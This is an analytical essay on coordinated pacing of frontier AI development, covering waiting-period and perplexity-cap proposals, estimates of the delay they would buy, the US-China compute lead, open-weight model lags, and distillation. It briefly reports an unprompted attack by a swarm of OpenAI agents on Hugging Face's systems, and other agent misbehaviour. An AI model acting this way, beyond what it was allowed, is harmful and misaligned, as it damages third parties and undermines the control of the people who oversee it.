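A developer that paces honestly gets 0.4. One that cheats gets 0.3448 if its rival notices at once and 0.4167 if its rival never notices. Cheating and honest pacing give the same result when the delay *L* before the rival notices satisfies e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.0167/0.0718 = 0.232, so *L* = 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61. Pacing survives if rivals see each other's progress within that time and collapses otherwise. With a delay of 0.61, the cheating developer builds a lead of about 0.3 before its rival reacts, and the rival never closes it.

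The units are abstract, so nobody can convert 0.61 into months. Delay matters only when the risk is between the lower and upper cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however well the firms can see each other, and above the upper cutoff, it survives any delay.

For companies in the middle range, openness about unreleased models is useful even if they care only about profit, because it keeps the rival from panicking. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators as one way to provide this openness. Companies can also publish internal figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives three: the share of AI research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Voluntary figures are weaker than inspection, since a company racing in secret could stop publishing or publish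 selectively.

### The proposals of 2026

The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes the bad equilibrium almost exactly. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it calls for the "technical and governance tools" that a joint slowdown would need. When it appeared in July, it had 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic.

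In September Amodei went further and proposed three steps, beginning with embedded evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition between them makes an agreement legally difficult. In the third step, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He had changed his mind partly because of recursive self-improvement and partly because, over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

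He also explained why he had thought a pause pointless in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and researching their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought that if slowing down provided "even an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous, and researchers used that time well, the risk of a serious failure would fall greatly.

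Amodei's November essay turns this into an outline for a law, with risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit and a broader system of pacing. The speed limit, the most specific part, would bar a company from using a much more capable model to improve later models for 60 to 90 days after training it, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

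On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a statement in which Altman added that the limits would rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people themselves became more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested that each laboratory adopt a common set of such limits and promise not to cross the next one until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

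Pachocki's plan is the closest real counterpart to Fudenberg and Koh's threshold, because its limit moves only when safety work advances. Amodei's waiting period depends on elapsed time, so it slows development by roughly the same amount however much researchers learn in the meantime.

As the measure for limits of this kind, Pachocki chose *perplexity*, which records how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. *Loss* is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. To show good faith, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, going back to GPT-3.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him accepting that this gives competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. In the hidden-progress model, that is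 a benefit.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the company's own curve and three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could also game it, and a cap on it would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the cap does not apply.

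Evidence from open-weight models suggests that a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that models with the same perplexity still gained capability over time, at 52% of the speed of the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). He doubts that the figure applies to closed models, especially if a cap made reinforcement learning the only way to make progress.

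### How much time the measures would buy

Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but the measures he proposes would gain much less. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tested them with its model of how AI research speeds up as AI takes over the work. The first milestone in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is an AI that can fully automate AI research, and the second is one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

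- A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, delays the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.
- Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, delays them by about two and four weeks.
- Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

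Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar results in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one they have to wait to use. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent models. All these delays are medians of very wide distributions.

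Critics have taken the numbers as proof that the offer is empty. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) changed the lower speed from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

If American companies alone adopted the 60-day wait while everyone else kept their speed, they would lose 126 days, more than the 93 by which Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed in December. The 14-day wait would use up about two-fifths of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because followers learn partly from the leader's models, including through distillation, and would slow down somewhat too.

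### A lead measured in chips

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as running AI research below its top speed, for instance by capping the compute laboratories use for it, while they continue to sell AI as before. Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to do this because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack thinks this compute advantage is the right thing to count, rather than a lead of a few months.

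Research speed grows more slowly than compute, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. That fits a rule that speed grows with the square root of compute (√3.5 ≈ 1.87). Under this rule, the American laboratory could match its rival's speed with 29% of its research compute. If it used 57%, twice as much compute as its rival, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and have the other 43% free for safety and security.

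The advantage depends heavily on the square root. If speed grew with compute to the power 0.3, the advantage would be about 1.5 times, and at 0.7 it would be 2.4 times. The claim also fits recent history poorly. A laboratory that worked 1.9 times as fast as its rival for a year would pull ahead by almost eleven months, yet the Americans lead by only a few months. Parrack expects compute to count for more as AI does more of the research, so the past may be a poor guide. The more likely explanation for the small lead is that followers get much of their progress from the leader. Parrack concedes that the American lead is illusory as long as rivals can distil models or steal weights and methods.

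The 9-to-1 ratio is about right, though estimates vary. Charts in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) give the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, or 6.4 to 1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a study that puts the ratio at roughly 11 to 1 if the US tightens its export controls on chips. The advantage should last for some years. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its sanctions as loosely as it does now, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly. Better methods would not necessarily close the gap in the meantime because, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains, a new method helps a laboratory with less compute catch up only if it helps that laboratory more than its rivals with more compute.

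Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much left for everything else, since (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. This assumes that the US matches China's research compute only once. If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI each matched it separately, the ratio would be 14. It would be about 9 if the US compute advantage were RAND's 6.4 instead of 9. Even that is a large advantage, and an economy that ran nine times as many AI workers might not need the best model.

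However, the compute advantage belongs to the United States as a whole, not to any one company. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its laboratories' chips. If it did, and the four American developers split the ninefold advantage equally, each would have 2.25 times China's compute and, by the square-root rule, only 1.5 times its speed. A single American company that capped its own research would also fall behind the other three, which have plenty of chips too. The argument therefore supports a cap that binds every American developer, and gives Anthropic very little justification for slowing down alone.

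Parrack adds that a developer may lose no time by keeping a steady pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. One company's bad year is limited evidence, but it shows that a careful pace should be compared with a race that includes accidents.

### Is any lead long enough?

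In May 2026, four months before Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was arguing for a longer lead over China. It wrote that the US and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they acted quickly to close the loopholes through which Chinese laboratories get American chips and to stop those laboratories from distilling American models. Anthropic reasoned that an advantage in chips compounds, because more compute allows more experiments, experiments produce better methods, and better models help build their successors. It thought the lead in May was at least several months.

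The locked-in lead would be as long as the year or two that Amodei wants to spend, but nobody has that lead yet. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories for customers, so it would profit from the measures whether or not they produced the lead. A long lead might also not make the leader more cautious. Anthropic argues that a close race makes companies release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate, and Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader with a large lead is the one that refuses to wait.

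Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short. He thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing confidently how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. No American lead will last that long, so he concludes that the US probably needs an agreement with China. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, the US would resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

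This is close to what Fudenberg and Koh's leader does when it slows, lets the follower catch up, and races again if the follower won't pace. In their model, a firm with a small lead loses little by trying this. But the model's firms can never move faster than speed 1, so a lead never grows by itself, and a firm that loses its lead loses only some profit. If recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow by itself, a failed attempt could be irreversible. People who expect that have a strong reason to oppose Lifland's plan, even if they share his fear of the technology.

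Four days after Amodei's September essay, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Donald Trump, who had posted a stream of messages against slowing down. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer is that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. Parrack adds, against the "gift" argument, that time spent securing model weights protects the lead, because a company that races with poor security may lose its model to a rival anyway.

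Others doubt that the lead matters as much as both sides assume. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slight edge in models would become military dominance when that also depends on factories, energy and logistics. He also asks how China would react if the US gained an overwhelming advantage. In Tan's model, a laggard that learns the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. When Anthropic showed in April what its Mythos Preview model could do to software, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The analyst was alarmed by the American lead but gave no hint of welcoming a slower race.

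The evidence on whether China would reciprocate is mixed. Anthropic reports that more researchers in Chinese laboratories and policy circles now worry about AI safety, but also that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Chinese executives complain most about the shortage of chips, and Amodei's proposal combines a slower pace with tighter export controls, so China would have to accept the restriction its companies most want to escape. But during a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. IFP, an American think tank that examined the employees' statement, recommends using the two governments' existing AI talks to prepare ways of verifying each other's restraint. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden progress, that work has to come before any joint slowdown, because otherwise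 either side could break its promise and the other would find out too late.

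## How far behind the followers are

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By the end of that month, published estimates of K3's lag ranged from five weeks to six months. That range is wider than any pause or waiting period an American company has proposed. Most of it comes from differences in which test is used and the date from which the lag is counted.

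### Counting the days

Raschka measures a lag by counting back to the first day a closed model had the same score, a method that works with any test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's main index, which combines about ten benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, so the lag was 103 days, or 3.4 months. The calculation doesn't include the 9-point gap to the best closed model, which already scored 60 by June.

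Scores seldom match exactly. On the same index, Kimi K3 scored above Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) therefore estimated the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Fitting a smooth curve through all the releases gave a lag of 2.9 months. A curve is less sensitive to one lucky release, but it can hide a real change of pace.

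The lag also grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out at the end of July. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open-weight model had overtaken Kimi K3 before then, the lag would have reached about 195 days before the new model cut it to 64. It would have averaged about 145 days, or 4.8 months, over that period, so launch-day figures understate how far behind followers usually are.

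Epoch AI deals with this by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number, and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because every score is an estimate, Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled results and treated the two models as level if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It would have been six if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

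The lag is probably closer to six months than four. The average gap in score was 8 points, so a four-month lag would mean the frontier was gaining 24 points a year. scaling01 fitted about 18 points a year for Anthropic and 14 for OpenAI. A six-month lag would mean 16 points a year, which fits those rates much better. The Anthropic fit left out Mythos Preview, which had no score on Epoch's index.

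All these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A leader considering a pause needs a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In July scaling01 projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview's April launch but only 5.3 months after the forecast. If Anthropic had stopped on the day Kimi K3 appeared, and Moonshot had kept to its trend, Anthropic would have stayed ahead for a little over five months. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gave a later date, 7 March 2027. Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview before both dates. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by 4 November, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 almost level with Mythos Preview.

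Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, while the political argument is about China and the United States. For the leading models, the two comparisons give nearly the same result, because the strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight. In Epoch's data, for example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1. American open-weight models, such as Amazon's Ergo, are further back.

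### One model, five lags

Several groups have measured GLM-5.2, and it shows how much the choice of test matters. Z.ai, its developer, made a claim about coding. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports two kinds of hacking test: short tasks that each involve one skill, such as finding a weakness in a program, and simulated attacks in which a model has to break into a whole company network by itself, in up to 32 steps. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers software, science, mathematics and hacking.

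| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Lag on 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking, short tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| All subjects together (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

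GLM-5.2 also matched Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's separate hacking tests, so the two governments' results agree on the subjects both tested. AISI treats its simulated attacks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them.

The lag is shortest where the developer chose the test. CAISI (2026) found the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, which it tested in April. The model seemed to be about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but it was about eight months behind on the set that CAISI fixed before it had any results. In three public mathematics contests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

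Developers can train towards public tests, on purpose or by accident, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do this more. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) suspects that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear right behind the leaders. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to that alone, since their models do well on many tests that nobody prepared for.

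A follower can also be level with the leaders in one skill and far behind in another. Kimi K3 entered at the top of a ranking in which people vote on web pages built by models. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it well below the leaders at hacking. In the 32-step network attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tests based on flaws in the Chrome browser's software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Lambert says there is very little evidence for professional work such as accounting, law and medicine. The one figure in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts Fable 5 92 points ahead of Kimi K3 on a test of such work. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

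Followers would look closer in AISI's tests if models were compared at equal cost. One simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz complains that Moonshot's results make its model look closer than it is, because Moonshot ran it at maximum effort, usually with many more tokens (fragments of text) than similar tests of its American rivals. He thought Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, and his median guess was six.

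### What a month is worth

To judge what the leader can do that the follower can't, we need to know how fast the frontier is moving as well as how many months the follower lags.

METR, a research organisation, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When this length doubles at regular intervals, a lag converts into a ratio:

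leader's task length ÷ follower's task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla fitted METR's data and found that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these figures imply that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can handle tasks of about 7 hours.

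Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models is shorter, at 3.9 months. If the frontier moved at that speed and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be 2.2. The faster rate is plausible, since scaling01 puts the doubling time for software tasks at about four months. The table gives the ratio for several lags. The last column shows the ratio if AI systems speed up AI research so much that task length doubles every two months.

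| Lag | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 3.9 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.1 | 16 |
| 12 months | 4.5 | 8.4 | 64 |

A constant lag in months can therefore mean a growing gap in task length. Even if the ratio stays at 1.74, the 5-hour difference between 12-hour and 7-hour tasks grows to 10 hours once both double. If progress also speeds up, the ratio itself rises while the lag stays the same. Mowshowitz was referring to this when he wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier models, "but the months are denser now".

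CAISI's scores can be converted into chances of success in a similar way. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a certain kind of task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. A follower eight months behind can therefore often solve tasks that are easy for the leader, but much less reliably. That is a serious handicap in long jobs, where one failed step can ruin the rest.

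### Is the gap closing?

Estimates of the trend conflict even more than estimates of the lag. AISI measured hacking lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for two models from spring 2026. But it warned that open-weight models might not repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a hacking lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in October 2026, which fits the warning, although Epoch and AISI use different tests. On Epoch's general index, the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The lag was about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka's launch-day figures show no clear direction either. They are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1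 in January 2025, and 95 and 64 for Moonshot's two models in 2026.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues against using a single trend line because each benchmark is useful only for a time. Researchers design a test to distinguish the models of the day, and it stops doing so once developers improve and the scores bunch near the top. In 2023, simple word problems and single-function programs could still distinguish Llama 2 70B from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper divides the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and compares the models of each era on that era's tests. In its account, the gap opens when a frontier laboratory makes an advance and closes as others work out how it was done.

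They also found that the time open-weight models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era. That is encouraging for followers, but three eras allow only two comparisons. The measure also covers only the first closed model in each era, so it doesn't show how far followers fall behind again once the leaders improve on that model.

Simple extrapolation has done badly. In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index, half in jest, until it reached zero on the date in its title. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Extrapolating from Mozilla's doubling times would repeat the mistake. If open-weight models really doubled every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5, they would be level in about eleven months, but followers can improve quickly while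 they copy known advances and slow down when they run out of them.

AISI describes the hacking lag as the time defenders have to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A leader that restricts a dangerous skill in its own models protects people for about that long. But a follower's model can be dangerous well before it catches up. Epoch reported in late October that GLM-5.3, which it had placed 6 to 7 months behind, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users received the update.

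### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every estimate so far uses models that outsiders could test. Epoch warns that its estimated lag may be too short because a model without enough public results gets no score.

The best-documented example is Mythos Preview. Citing Anthropic's documentation, scaling01 reports that employees could use the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched it 42 days later, on 7 April, without a general release. The public got Fable 5, a model of nearly the same strength, after another 63 days, on 9 June.

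Those dates change the lag of any follower that reaches this level. Ergo's weights came out on 1 December and matched Fable 5, which gives a lag of 175 days. If Mythos Preview was at least as strong as Fable 5 on Raschka's index, the lag was 238 days from its launch, or 280 days from its first use inside Anthropic. However, the version employees had in February may not have been the one Anthropic launched.

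One case isn't enough to establish a typical delay, and this model was unusual because its skill at hacking led to international warnings. In mid-July scaling01 supposed that Anthropic had already finished training Fable 5.1, which became public on 1 September. If that was right, the delay was again at least six weeks. Followers have private models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. Moonshot was selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, and scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in American laboratories could add about a month to the true gap. With a hidden delay of four to six weeks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days on 3 December would be about 120 to 135 days.

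Customers, including governments that buy AI services, can rely on the public lag because they can't use unreleased models. The internal lag matters more if recursive self-improvement has begun, since a model can start building its successor long before anyone outside the company sees it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the internal lag also determines whether firms can trust each other to slow down.

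### These followers are trying to go fast

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek do not appear to be holding back. They release new flagship models every few months, and Kimi K3 has nearly twice as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their lags reflect developers going as fast as their chips, staff and money allow. Other things being equal, the measured lags are therefore a lower bound for a bloc that has the same resources but deliberately goes slower.

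A bloc with more chips than Moonshot could work below its top speed and still be only three months behind the frontier. With its processors and its rights to OpenAI's models, Microsoft could plan in 2025 to trail by about as much as the best Chinese companies do when working at full speed. A bloc without such advantages would have to work as hard as those companies to stay that close, so it would hardly count as a slower bloc.

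Even a well-equipped follower falls further behind unless it advances as fast as the leader. If it starts three months behind and works at 80% of the leader's speed, it will be 5.4 months behind after a year and 7.8 after two. With frontier task length doubling every 5.5 months, the leader would go from handling tasks 1.5 times as long as the follower's to 2.7 times as long over those two years. If a bloc advances only as fast as its safety work allows, its lag will therefore keep growing unless the frontier slows down as well.

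## How followers catch up, and what stops them

Moonshot and Z.ai stay within a few months of companies that own far more chips, partly because followers get help from the leader, whether or not the leader wants to give it. If followers depend heavily on this help, a bloc that slows down while leading will slow its pursuers too, and a bloc with a smaller budget can hope to stay close behind the frontier.

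### What a follower gets from the leader

Knowing that an idea works saves a follower some searching. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI reports that some used several times less compute. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1 used a tenth as much as o1, but its o1 figure is a guess. Followers must also find out how to make the method work. MiniMax and Z.ai, two of the Chinese companies, still spend much more compute on experiments than on the final training of their models.

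Published methods help followers less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Outsiders can sometimes catch up with very little published information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress meanwhile.

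Staff who change employers take methods with them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) suggested that this had become the main way efficiency improvements spread, but did not estimate how much time it saves. Staff also move to the leading developers, which pay better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

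Better evidence exists for the two remaining kinds of help, which are falling costs and the outputs of the leader's models.

### Falling costs help both sides

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of that.

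Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance takes less money over time, so more developers can do it. The *performance effect* is that a given amount of money buys a better model over time, which helps the richest developer as much as anyone.

By their figures, the computation that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together these cut the cost of a given result by a factor of 2^(12/24 + 12/9), or about 3.6, each year. For example, suppose a leader spends $1 billion on each training run, a follower spends $100 million, and a new capability costs $1 billion today.

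| Years from now | Cost of the capability | What $100 million buys, at today's prices | What $1 billion buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $281 million | $356 million | $3.6 billion |
| 2 | $79 million | $1.3 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 3 | $22 million | $4.5 billion | $45 billion |

The follower can afford the capability after about 22 months, but the leader's budget still buys ten times as much as the follower's. If the leader doubles its spending and the follower doesn't, the lag grows to 28 months. Leaders have raised their budgets faster than others, and they keep many of their better methods and custom chips to themselves.

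A tenfold gap in spending therefore predicts a lag of nearly two years, but the measured lags are three to eight months. This estimate is crude, because the nine-month figure comes from image recognition and a follower can concentrate its money on one large run. Even so, falling costs alone can't explain why Chinese developers are so close to the frontier.

The leader's advantage also depends on the task. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement is now worth almost nothing. On tasks with such a ceiling, the leader stops improving and the access effect lets everyone else catch up. Where one side wins at the other's expense, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can be worth a great deal. A deliberate follower could therefore serve many ordinary customers well and still lose to frontier models in direct competition.

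### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation works best when the answers include the reasoning, which American companies mostly hide. Companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The savings depend on how small the new model is, but smaller models also tend to score lower. DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. Versions of Alibaba's Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters, 49.1% with 7 billion and 33.8% with 1.5 billion. Distilled models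 may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes distillation as a way to start a model off in a new field. A developer might use around a million prompts to give the model its first reasoning habits. Most of the later gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so another company's outputs can't provide them. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, for reasons that are unclear.

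AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents on using US models to train Chinese ones. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said this appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and train on it repeatedly.

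### The dispute of 2026

In February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's staff had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

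In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert estimated from Anthropic's figures that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens of training data, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's share was too small to matter. The total is much more than the 20 billion tokens in one dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, and he thought it could meaningfully improve a model. He still did not consider distillation a crucial factor, or think anyone could easily express its effect in months.

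In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had named, and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies wrote that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but their summary gives no figure for either.

Some of the details are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after R1. The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, and Lambert thinks its data probably had no effect on K3. The agencies and Lambert could both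 be right, since MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a company can start collecting data at once, but turning the data into a better model takes longer.

Reuters's only account of the Chinese government's response comes from an American official, who said that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. The official also said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know how Chinese developers work told Reuters that distillation was one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

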